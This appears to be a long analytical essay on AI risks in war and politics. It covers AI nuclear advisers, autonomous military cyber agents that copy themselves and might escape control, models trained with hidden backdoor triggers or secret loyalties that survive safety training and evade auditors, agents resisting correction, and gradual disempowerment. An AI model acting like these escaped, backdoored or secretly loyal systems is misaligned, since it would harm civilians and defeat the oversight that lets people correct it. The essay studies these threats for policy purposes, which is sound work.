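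A government might use the same AI model in its foreign ministry, its intelligence service and its military headquarters. Reports from all three could then contain the same mistake, and their agreement would look like strong confirmation. Generals are less likely to all make the same mistake, because they differ from one another. The risk of shared mistakes would exist even if AI advisers were no worse on average than the generals they assist, which may be true, since human players escalate too.

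The larger gap in the evidence is how often a president would follow AI advice. The models in these experiments either played by themselves or answered questions, so no human leader had to decide whether to do what they recommended. The experiments provide good evidence that AI advice on war varies with the model, the wording and the deadline, but only weak evidence of how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis.

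### Petrov's false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre that monitored early-warning satellites. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very tense. The computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, he did not trust the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

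An AI adviser trained on past alarms would have learned only from false ones, since no country had ever launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. It might have dismissed this alarm, but it would also have dismissed a real one. An adviser trained on military exercises, where a missile warning usually means an attack is under way, might well have reported an attack.

A better adviser would have combined the alarm with how likely an attack was beforehand. By Bayes' rule,

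odds after the alarm = odds before × P(alarm if attack) / P(alarm if no attack)

Suppose, for illustration, that the satellites always detect an attack and give a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack that night is initially 1 in 100,000, the alarm raises it to only about 1%. If frightened officials put the initial chance at 1 in 100, the alarm raises it to 91%. Petrov's point about the number of missiles would lower that 91% to 9%, assuming that only one attack in 100 would begin with so few and that false alarms usually show only a few.

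An AI adviser that had read about American nuclear plans could have made the same point as Petrov, so it might have supported him. But it could not have learned from past data whether the prior probability of an American attack was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. It would probably have taken that figure from its Soviet owners, whose leaders seriously feared an American first strike in 1983.

If the adviser had reported an attack, Petrov might still have overruled it, because he already distrusted the satellites and could see that the radar showed nothing. The adviser's report would have added little, since it would have relied on the same satellites, but in the few minutes he had, Petrov could easily have mistaken it for independent confirmation. He later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and he thought it was lucky that he was on duty that night.

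Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack. One officer's decision is also not enough to estimate how often people overrule machines. Giving today's models the same scenario would not help much either, because their training data includes accounts of the incident and its outcome.

### Promises about human control

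According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have promised, in varying terms, that people will always decide whether to use them. They are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The list does not include North Korea or Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

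These promises rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but not one that persuades a president to launch them. If an AI system had told Petrov's superiors that an attack was under way and they had ordered a launch, humans would still have made the decision. The promises would also be hard to verify, because a government would have to show other countries some of its most secret computer systems.

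By September 2026, militaries were adding AI to the nuclear command sensors, warning systems and decision aids that inform launch decisions, according to Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology. In their foreword to a survey by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, they write that policy still keeps AI out of the launch decisions themselves.

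More than 100 national security practitioners answered the survey's questions about advanced AI. Most thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was already at or above the level they personally found acceptable. They would not prioritize developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems, and they leaned towards safety over speed. They named speed of response as the most significant gap in defending against AI threats, which fits the concern about lost decision time and also explains why militaries want AI advice.

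The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, supported the survey. Shanahan and Reiner say they chose the sample size to avoid bias, but a larger sample cannot correct for bias in who agrees to take part. The answers are opinions about AI, not measurements of it, but they matter because some respondents help decide how governments use it.

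The practitioners disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control over AI before it mattered, but they agreed that the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. Without that capacity, the government would have to rely largely on the companies selling it an AI adviser to find out whether the adviser's recommendations change under a deadline, as GPT-5.2's play did.

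## Handing attacks over to military agents

A president can reject bad advice from an AI system, but nobody has that chance if an agent carries out the attack itself. Delegated force is destruction by weapons or software in which a machine makes a choice that an officer would otherwise have made, such as the target, timing or route.

### How much a person still decides

Suppose an officer sends a drone to destroy rocket launchers. If she must approve each attack, the drone sends her a picture and fires only when she presses a button. If she can only interrupt, the drone announces a target and fires 20 seconds later unless she stops it. If she only sets the aim beforehand, she enters "rocket launchers inside this square", and the drone finds one and fires without contacting her again. Soldiers call these three arrangements a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, respectively.

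An officer supervising too many drones can't check every attack in time to stop it. If she watches 30, and each finds a target every ten minutes, she gets a new target every 20 seconds on average. If she needs a minute to study each picture, she can examine only a third of the targets, and the other attacks go ahead without review. Officers who must approve each attack can also end up doing so with little scrutiny. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Israeli officers had often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked for bombing in Gaza. The Israeli army disputed this account and said that its analysts checked targets independently.

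Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, promised in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that "we would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". "Out of the loop" is ambiguous, since somebody always gives the first order. Deploying an agent that attacks preset targets by itself would be consistent with that promise only if choosing the targets counts as being in the loop.

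### The route to the target

Now suppose the officer orders an agent to disable a server in an enemy headquarters and lets it find its own way in. The headquarters has no internet connection, but a contractor who also services a water company sometimes connects a laptop to its network. The agent breaks into the water company, copies itself to the laptop and reaches the server, crashing the system that controls the town's pumps along the way. It then asks the officer for permission to disable the server, she agrees, and it does so.

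The officer approved the attack on the server, but nobody approved the break-in at the water company that cut off the water. The officer had only set the aim there. Asking how much a person decided about each harmful act is therefore clearer than asking how much they decided about the whole mission.

An AI agent carrying out a cyberattack has to break into every network it passes through, whereas a cruise missile can fly over a town without touching it. Hyrum Anderson, who heads the AI security firm Abundant, raised this problem about ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army programme to build such agents. In Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, he asks whether an agent might take down an American water utility because the enemy had set up its own control systems there. An officer could list the networks the agent may enter, but she may not foresee all the ones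 it needs. She could require it to request approval before entering a new one, but each request sends a signal that might reveal the agent.

### What armed forces are building

*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (US Department of War, 2026) tells the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to adopt AI much faster. In this memorandum of 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth demands the newest models within 30 days of their public release and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system pursues the aims people intended.

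One of the strategy's seven main projects, Agent Network, develops agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The agents search intelligence and present commanders with options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". If so, a commander would approve each attack, but she may not have time to judge the options.

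ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army programme, would delegate more. The Intercept reported on it in October, using documents the Army circulated to possible contractors. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, the programme is mainly for offensive missions, and its project page requires an agent that "must operate with minimal human oversight". Operators can set triggers beforehand that determine what the agent attacks and where. In one scenario, an agent loaded onto a laptop finds other targets on the same network and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. The agents would disable or delete their targets, report back as little as possible and then erase themselves.

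Nobody outside the programme knows whether a working tool exists. The Army examined 65 proposals and heard from five companies in early October, and KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE* reports that it chose one on 8 October for a future contract. Army Cyber Command, which runs the programme, did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage. It is unclear how a preset trigger would distinguish a military server from a similar civilian one.

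The same command already has agents working on the Army's own networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a human was in the loop for all of the agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. He wants to give them more freedom as they prove themselves.

Other countries' best-known systems are physical weapons. Since the 1990s Israel has sold the Harpy, a drone that searches an area for enemy radars and dives into one without human approval. Many Ukrainian drones steer themselves over the last few hundred metres because Russian jamming cuts the radio link, but an operator has usually picked the target by then. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets alone, though Ukraine is not a neutral source. China's army has been looking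 to put language models into its command and intelligence systems, according to CNAS's *Off Target* (2026). Cyber agents are much easier to hide than drones. ECHOTRIBBLE became public only because the Army needed contractors, so the lack of similar documents from China or Russia is weak evidence that they have no such programme.

### How a military agent could threaten everyone's infrastructure

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that fully autonomous cyber weapons could cause a catastrophe long before superintelligence. They first argue that such weapons are feasible. Security specialists divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from scouting the target to doing the damage. By 2025, AI tools could do the first six almost alone. The seventh needs a model that directs the other tools and decides what to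 do next, which they thought possible but not yet reliable. Claude Mythos Preview has since completed a whole simulated attack, which strengthens their claim.

Dubber and Lazar argue that governments will aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening such services is a good way to coerce another country. There is some support for this. According to the Russian news site Mail.ru, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the Pentagon planned AI tools to find weak points in China's power grids and utilities. Dubber and Lazar also expect competition to push governments to field the agents before testing them fully. Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment is nearly an official statement of that policy.

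Their last premise is that an escaped cyber agent would be very hard to get rid of. A drone that nobody controls soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so they compare losing control of one to an industrial accident. A cyber agent needs neither and can copy itself. It could also split its model among many machines and replace any part that defenders delete. If all these premises hold, an agent built to shut down one country's power grid could escape control and spread to every country's grid.

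*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* partly supports the last premise. It describes an AI-driven worm that spread by itself across a test network and ran on computing power stolen from the machines it infected. But the test network had no security staff hunting the worm for months. Dubber and Lazar accept that a model split among distant machines would also be slow, and they expect engineers to need a few more years to solve this.

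They answer three objections:

- **The agents would be too fragile.** Real networks are messy, and an enemy would feed the agents false information. Dubber and Lazar reply that data on a network comes in fixed, labelled formats, which are much easier to interpret than a drone's view of a battlefield. NotPetya and WannaCry, another simple malicious program of 2017, together did over $14 billion of damage without adapting to anything.
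- **Defenders would notice such large programs.** In several past breaches, however, thieves moved hundreds of gigabytes before anybody noticed. An agent could also put full copies on a few powerful machines and only tiny programs on the rest.
- **Governments could ban them.** Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and an inspector who saw the secret flaws they exploit would make them worthless. They also leak. A group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and criminals soon used them.

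The reply about WannaCry and NotPetya also shows how incomplete the argument is, since no country needed years to recover from either. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) calls self-sustaining rogue agents more speculative than agents deliberately used as tools, but says they would be extremely hard to detect if they appeared. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents are also supposed to erase themselves, which would prevent a lasting infection if it worked every time. If it failed on one machine in a thousand, a few copies might remain that even the Army could not find. Dubber and Lazar recommend manual controls and backups that do not depend on computers. A water company that can operate its pumps by hand would have them running again within days, whatever the agent did.

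### Weapons that learned the wrong aim

In 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi missile through, and 28 American soldiers died. Engineers can find such an error by reading the program, then correct it. CNAS explains why this may not work for an agent that has learned the wrong aim. In one experiment it describes, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right.

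A military agent could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose that in every exercise the enemy's command server is the busiest machine on the network, and the agent learns to disable the busiest machine. It would pass all its tests, but in a war where the busiest machine belonged to a hospital, it would disable the hospital's machine instead of the command server.

As with other misdirected aims, greater skill would make things worse by helping the agent find the hospital faster. Testing would not reveal the problem unless someone thought to include a busier civilian machine in the exercise. The agent would go on to attack one hospital after another, whereas a merely unreliable agent would make scattered errors. CNAS adds that a misaligned agent may also resist attempts to correct it.

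War could make such failures more likely, because it produces situations that nobody trained for, and enemies try to create those situations. Companies usually train models to be honest and harmless, while a military agent has to deceive and destroy when authorized, and only then. CNAS considers this meaningfully harder to teach. Most of its evidence comes from laboratory tests of civilian models, some contrived. In March, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it noted that models had behaved worse in experiments than in use.

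### The case for delegation

The best reason to let agents act alone is that an enemy's agents may attack too quickly for people to respond. In an Army exercise in April 2026, the simulated enemy launched repeated waves of cyberattacks that adapted to the defences, arguably faster than a person could keep up. Eubank told reporters that it was "just unrealistic" to tell people to patch faster, according to Breaking Defense. An agent can disconnect a computer it judges to be infected within a second, and a person can reconnect it later if the agent was wrong.

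Delegation might also deter attacks. A country that could lose its government or its internet connection in a first strike could have agents ready to retaliate without orders. Dubber and Lazar call this a "cyber dead hand" and think it would appeal to small countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. It would deter enemies only if they knew about it, and a false alarm could set it off with no person there to question the warning, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when a Soviet computer reported incoming American missiles.

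Handing attacks to agents could also spare soldiers on both sides. Bombing a radar station may kill the pilot and the station's crew, and an agent could avoid those deaths by switching the radar off for an hour.

Agents might make fewer mistakes than people. They do not panic or take revenge, and they can check a map of hospitals before every attack. In a 2009 book, the roboticist Ronald Arkin tried to design autonomous weapons that would behave more ethically than human soldiers. William Marcellino of RAND doubts that current AI is ready for this. He told The Intercept that Americans trust a 19-year-old marine with a loaded weapon because he knows enough about the world to recognise what he probably shouldn't do. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that when even a careful machine kills the wrong people, there is nobody a court could justly hold responsible.

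A lower error rate also does not guarantee fewer victims. If officers order 100 attacks and 10% hit the wrong target, there are 10 mistakes. If agents cut the rate to 4% but make attacks so cheap and safe that the officers order 500, there are 20.

### How speed removes checks on both sides

Critics reply that speed gives neither side a lasting advantage, because each country's gain forces the other to drop its own checks. Take two rival countries, A and B, whose officers approve every cyberattack. With invented numbers, their choices might look like this:

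| | A's chance of prevailing | B's chance of prevailing | Chance of a serious accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep approval | 50% | 50% | Almost zero |
| Only A drops it | 70% | 30% | 2% |
| Only B drops it | 30% | 70% | 2% |
| Both drop it | 50% | 50% | 4% |

Whatever B does, A gains 20 percentage points by dropping approval and adds 2 points to the risk of an accident. It does better to keep approval only if

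0.02 × L > 0.20 × V

where L is the harm that an accident would do to A and V is the value to A of prevailing. The accident must therefore be more than ten times as bad for A as losing. B faces the same choice. If both consider an accident only five times as bad, both drop approval, and they end up with the same chances as before and a 4% risk of disaster.

The result depends on how much approval slows A down. Hackers often need weeks to prepare an attack on a power grid, so waiting ten more minutes for an officer's approval would hardly matter. If dropping approval gained A only one point instead of 20, A should still require it even if an accident were little more than half as bad as losing. Speed is therefore a much stronger reason to drop approval when defending one's own network than when attacking someone else's. ECHOTRIBBLE's designers seem to have another reason to limit oversight,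 because an agent hiding in an enemy network may reveal itself by asking for permission.

There is already some evidence of pressure to relax the checks. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, Eubank asked, "How do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?" He wants to reduce them as the agents show what they can do, and says that none has strayed so far. That is a better reason than fear of falling behind. Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go* reports that human oversight may remain the default in peacetime, while officials work out when to allow agents more autonomy. If they allow it mainly in a crisis, the checks would disappear when a mistake could start a war.

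### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement and was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. In late 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force. The group works by consensus, so one military power can block a text. Any treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for further talks in the UN General Assembly, but Russia voted against.

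The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, with limits on the rest. This might work reasonably well for drones, which inspectors can find and count. But international talks on autonomous weapons concern lethal ones, and an agent that shuts down pumps may not count as lethal. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but explicitly excludes cyber tools. The laws of war still forbid attacks on civilians, but they do not require an officer to approve each computer break-in.

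### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Without a treaty, the companies that make the models can try to set their own limits. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, according to UA.News' *Anthropic asks US appeals court to reconsider case over Pentagon decision*. Hegseth's strategy requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". In March 2026, after negotiations failed, he declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the department to bar its contractors from using Claude in department work.

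Anthropic won one of the resulting cases and lost the other. In August, a federal court in California ruled that the designation under the first law was unlawful and that it punished the company for speaking out. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. The Pentagon had argued that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found this concern reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

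In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has overturned similar rulings before.

The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which covers much more than the two uses Anthropic names. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him asking in the interview who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers".

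His worry about refusals is serious, since a weapon that stops working in battle can kill the people who rely on it. That is a good reason to buy a different model, but a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for other work. A final victory for Anthropic would limit how the government may treat a supplier that refuses, but it would not stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons with models from companies that agree to supply them.

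## Power moving away from most people

Governments and firms have always needed large numbers of people, which gives ordinary people some power over them. For example, a ruler whose army refuses to fire on a crowd usually has nobody else to send, whereas the Pentagon can replace an AI supplier that refuses to cooperate. Agents could weaken ordinary people's power in two ways. In a seizure, a few people use agents to take control of a country and free themselves from anyone who could stop them. In gradual disempowerment, governments and firms come to need people less, and people lose influence over them without anyone taking control.

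Some cases involve both gradual disempowerment and a seizure of power. Suppose a finance minister replaces retiring tax inspectors with agents to save money. Ten years later, a new president orders the agents to go after his opponents, and no inspectors are left to refuse or tell a newspaper. The minister's decision was a step in the gradual disempowerment, and the president's order is part of the seizure. A court could convict the president but not the minister, who broke no law and meant no harm.

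### Why coups need cooperation

In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some commanders ignored orders to drag the members out, many soldiers moved slowly, and the parliament voted against the decree within three hours. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this kind of check, even in established democracies. They worry most about heads of state, military leaders and the people who run the leading AI projects.

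Suppose a plot needs n people to do as they are told, and each has an independent chance q of refusing or exposing it. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − q)^n

If each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 8% for a plot that needs 50 people and 77% for one that needs 5. In practice, refusals are not independent, because officers often join whichever side they expect to win. One public refusal can therefore make a whole plot fail, which gives plotters another reason to involve as few people as possible.

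A leader could use AI systems that obey only him to replace people who might refuse his orders. Much of a crackdown is office work, such as reading messages, listing suspects and preparing charges, which agents could do with no more than human-level skill. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by a researcher with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, describes a scenario in which a government uses a data centre full of AI tax officials against its opponents. Unlike human officials, they would not leak, blow the whistle or resign. Replacing soldiers is harder because it takes large numbers of robots and drones that work reliably without crews, and producing them depends on factories at least as much as on the AI's intelligence.

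Someone at an AI company could also train a model to be secretly loyal to him and then sell it to the army. A crude version of this is possible with models far below human level. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A similar hidden trigger might disable an army's drones during a coup. An agent that decided for itself when to act, fooled inspectors and passed its loyalty on to the next model would need much more skill, probably at least that of a top human expert.

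Inspectors have some chance of finding such a loyalty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed was the only one with just a customer's access to the model, without its weights or training data. An army that buys a model from a company may well have the same limited access.

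Finally, a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan operations, break into networks or design weapons. This is the step most likely to need agents beyond human level. Davidson and colleagues focus on AI that surpasses top experts in such fields, and think one project could get far ahead if AI sped up AI development. Human-level agents would give a group much less of an advantage if its opponents had them too, unless it could run many more copies, such as a million to their thousand.

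Before superintelligence, the most plausible of these routes is replacing officials with agents, but even that has limits. Agents still fail at many ordinary jobs, so a ruler who dismissed his staff too early would have a government that barely worked. He would also still depend on the people who run the power stations and data centres. And if his agents had misdirected aims, he would already have dismissed the officers who could have helped him stop them.

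### Whether agents should refuse

If human refusals stop coups, developers could build agents that refuse too. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to follow the law and decline to help with a coup. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* argues that relying on a model's good character is doomed to fail. An agent inside a secret network can't go home and read the news as a human official can, so it may not know that its task is part of a power grab. Armed forces will also want models that rarely refuse. The piece also opposes letting an AI system decide for itself to leak classified information, although it says Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance did some good.

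He would rather give parliaments, courts and the press strong AI systems for checking what the government does. An AI monitor can read any number of documents, so officials could not hide wrongdoing in a mass of them. It could also be allowed to see more secrets than a human inspector, because its owners can erase its memory afterwards.

His argument is strong for cases like the tax agents, where each audit looks normal by itself, but weaker for an order to fire on a parliament, which an agent could recognise as wrong without wider context. Monitoring also fails if nobody acts on the findings, and he notes that legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check.

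### When institutions need people less

People could lose power gradually without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that large institutions stay roughly on people's side partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions depend on human work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than votes, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

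A woman can buy coffee because someone pays her to work, and farmers, drivers and baristas supply it because they want her money. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US output for over a century. If agents did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want. Competition would also push firms to let agents make decisions, since a firm whose managers review every purchase may lose to one whose agents buy in seconds. If people expect this shift, they could speed it up. A student who thinks agents will soon do all the accounting has little reason to study it, and a shortage of accountants would give firms another reason to use agents.

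People could lose influence while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose people control 90% of all income and AI systems control the other 10%, for example through companies that agents run. If people's income grows by 3% a year and the AI systems' by 15%, the shares change as follows:

| | People's income | People's share of all income |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 90% |
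| After 20 years | 181 | 50% |
| After 40 years | 326 | 10% |

(These numbers are invented.) Most people would probably see little to complain about in those forty years. Under absolute disempowerment, by contrast, people can no longer meet their basic needs, for example because data centres outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has also depended on people, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. Once agents write, recommend and respond to much of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading among machines regardless of its effect on people. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models can now take on the same personality after a few lines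 of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models can easily reproduce it.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need led states to provide schools and extend political rights. Some oil-rich states need their citizens' taxes much less, and they use oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal while giving everyone else little say. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies could treat its citizens the same way. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so strong institutions can survive such a change.

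### How each could weaken the others' resistance

Governments regulate companies, and public opinion influences governments. These connections should help the systems restrain one another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they can also spread the harm. For decades, the tobacco industry spent money to influence laws and attitudes to smoking. AI companies could likewise use their profits to win over politicians and the public, which would help them replace more workers and earn more.

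A remedy in one area can also shift the problem to another. If agents take most jobs, the government could tax their owners and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer relied on taxes from their work. If AI-made propaganda spread, the government could restrict it, but that would give officials more control over what citizens read. Giving voters more direct power would limit those officials, but it would also give propaganda that persuaded voters more influence over the government.

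This reasoning explains why fixing one system at a time may not be enough, but it doesn't show that the damage always outweighs the benefit. Retired people in many rich countries live largely on state pensions and work little, yet politicians rarely dare to cut those pensions because retirees vote in large numbers. Voting can therefore protect people the economy doesn't need, at least while elections are fair and most other voters have jobs.

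### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, takes the economic argument to its extreme in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his thought experiment, companies sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions. The software manages staff better than the managers do. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry.

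Highly automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They pay their workers generously to leave and replace them with machines. Because banks are too slow, the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose track of what the firms are doing. Prices fall and people have plenty of everything, so nobody can prove in court that the firms have harmed consumers.

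By the time people realise that the firms are not acting in their interests, they depend on the firms for survival and cannot shut them down. The firms eventually use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers replaced before managers and once with banks that automate and keep up. In the bank version, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and grow rich, so the stricter countries give in. All three versions end the same way. He compares the process to friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there whoever leads and even if one wanders off for a while. Similarly, correcting or closing one company would not stop the web, because its competitors would take its place. He therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as improve individual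 AI systems.

It is unclear why the owners would let their firms' agents use up the oxygen that the owners themselves need. Agents that served the owners would not do this, so the deadly ending seems to require agents with misdirected aims as well as competition. Critch does include such aims, since his firms pursue goals that emerged from training and that nobody fully understands. Competition alone can still do serious damage, as it does with carbon emissions, because each firm's owners suffer only a tiny part of the harm it causes. But if the agents obeyed their owners, the more likely result would be a habitable world in which most people had little say.

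### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is one of a sudden event, typically caused by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds through smaller disruptions that make society more fragile, until some event sets off a collapse from which society cannot recover.

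Her example of an accumulative catastrophe takes place in 2040. For years, AI has spread disinformation, helped criminals break into household devices, extended surveillance and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered, but in this one markets crash, riots break out, and governments cannot calm people who no longer believe anything they are told. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

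Kasirzadeh acknowledges that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, but argues that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide. However, most economies were growing again within two years, so it is poor evidence that the world cannot recover.

Seizure and gradual disempowerment do not fit neatly into her distinction. A coup is sudden but does not require superintelligence, and it may succeed only because agents have been replacing officials for years. Gradual disempowerment happens in small steps but may never lead to a collapse. In the income table, nothing breaks down in forty years, and no single event would alert people that they were losing control.

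### Owners and voters

People still own the companies and elect the governments that use agents, so they could set rules for the agents. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* argues that voters would not put up with becoming a permanent underclass. It says that neither main US party has many principled believers in an entirely free market, and that dislike of AI unites voters on both sides. If AI hurt most voters financially, the government would have to respond.

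His argument assumes that democracy survives, which he recognises many people doubt. It is a good answer to predictions that job losses alone would make most people powerless, but not to the danger that someone seizes power. Kulveit and colleagues would add that elections could continue while mattering less and less, for example if ministers relied on AI systems to work out which laws to pass and even what the existing law was.

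Ownership may protect people less than votes do, partly because many people own very little. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that even large owners lose power when technology changes fast. England's landed aristocrats were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began, and they still lost power to entrepreneurs. But they lost it slowly, many of their families stayed rich, and the people who overtook them were also human. The example shows that owning old assets is not enough to keep power, but it is weak evidence about people who own shares in AI companies.

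### A preference for people

Many people would rather have a human nurse, priest or judge, and might keep paying for one even if an agent were cheaper. This could preserve many jobs. But people's preferences affect the economy only to the extent that they have money to spend on them. In the income table, people could employ one another as nurses and musicians for all forty years, even as the share of the economy shaped by their preferences fell from 90% to 10%.

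People do not always prefer humans to AI. Kulveit and colleagues point to the growing number of people who describe AI models as close friends. They also cite a study by Porter and Machery in which readers could not tell AI poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more highly.

Citizens can use the law to insist that human officials make important decisions. The European Union already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machines. Such a rule preserves human influence only if officials judge each case themselves, rather than approving hundreds of benefit refusals a day on an agent's advice.

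### Competition among agents

Competition among groups with equally good agents is a good defence against a seizure of power. Davidson and colleagues want several parties to share access to the most capable systems so that no small group has exclusive access.

Competition is a poor defence against gradual disempowerment because it drives the process. In the production web scenario, no firm dominates the others, and each replaces its human managers because it would otherwise fall behind its rivals. Measures that reduce the risk of a seizure of power can therefore make gradual disempowerment worse, and vice versa. A government that limited advanced AI to a few licensed companies could slow the replacement of workers and officials, but those companies would be much better placed to seize power.

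Some measures avoid this trade-off. Requiring an independent human inspector to approve tax audits would make it harder to seize power and keep the tax office dependent on people. It would also cost money, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more such rules cost, the harder firms and governments will try to get around them.

### Time to notice and correct

A process that takes decades gives people many chances to stop it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that increases the danger but none that limits it. He argues that society in their scenarios moves towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, whereas real people organise, resist and change their minds. He cites the historian Alex Roland's view that an invention opens a door but people still decide whether to walk through it.

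The criticism is fair but a little overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene. They answer the criticism's general point by arguing that people may fail to coordinate even if they see the danger, because each firm or country that holds back loses ground to the others.

Resisting gradual disempowerment may not make the future safer, because it could lead to a seizure of power. Jedlička expects that the mere anticipation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity". A government that feared a violent uprising over AI might rush to replace soldiers who sympathised with the crowd.

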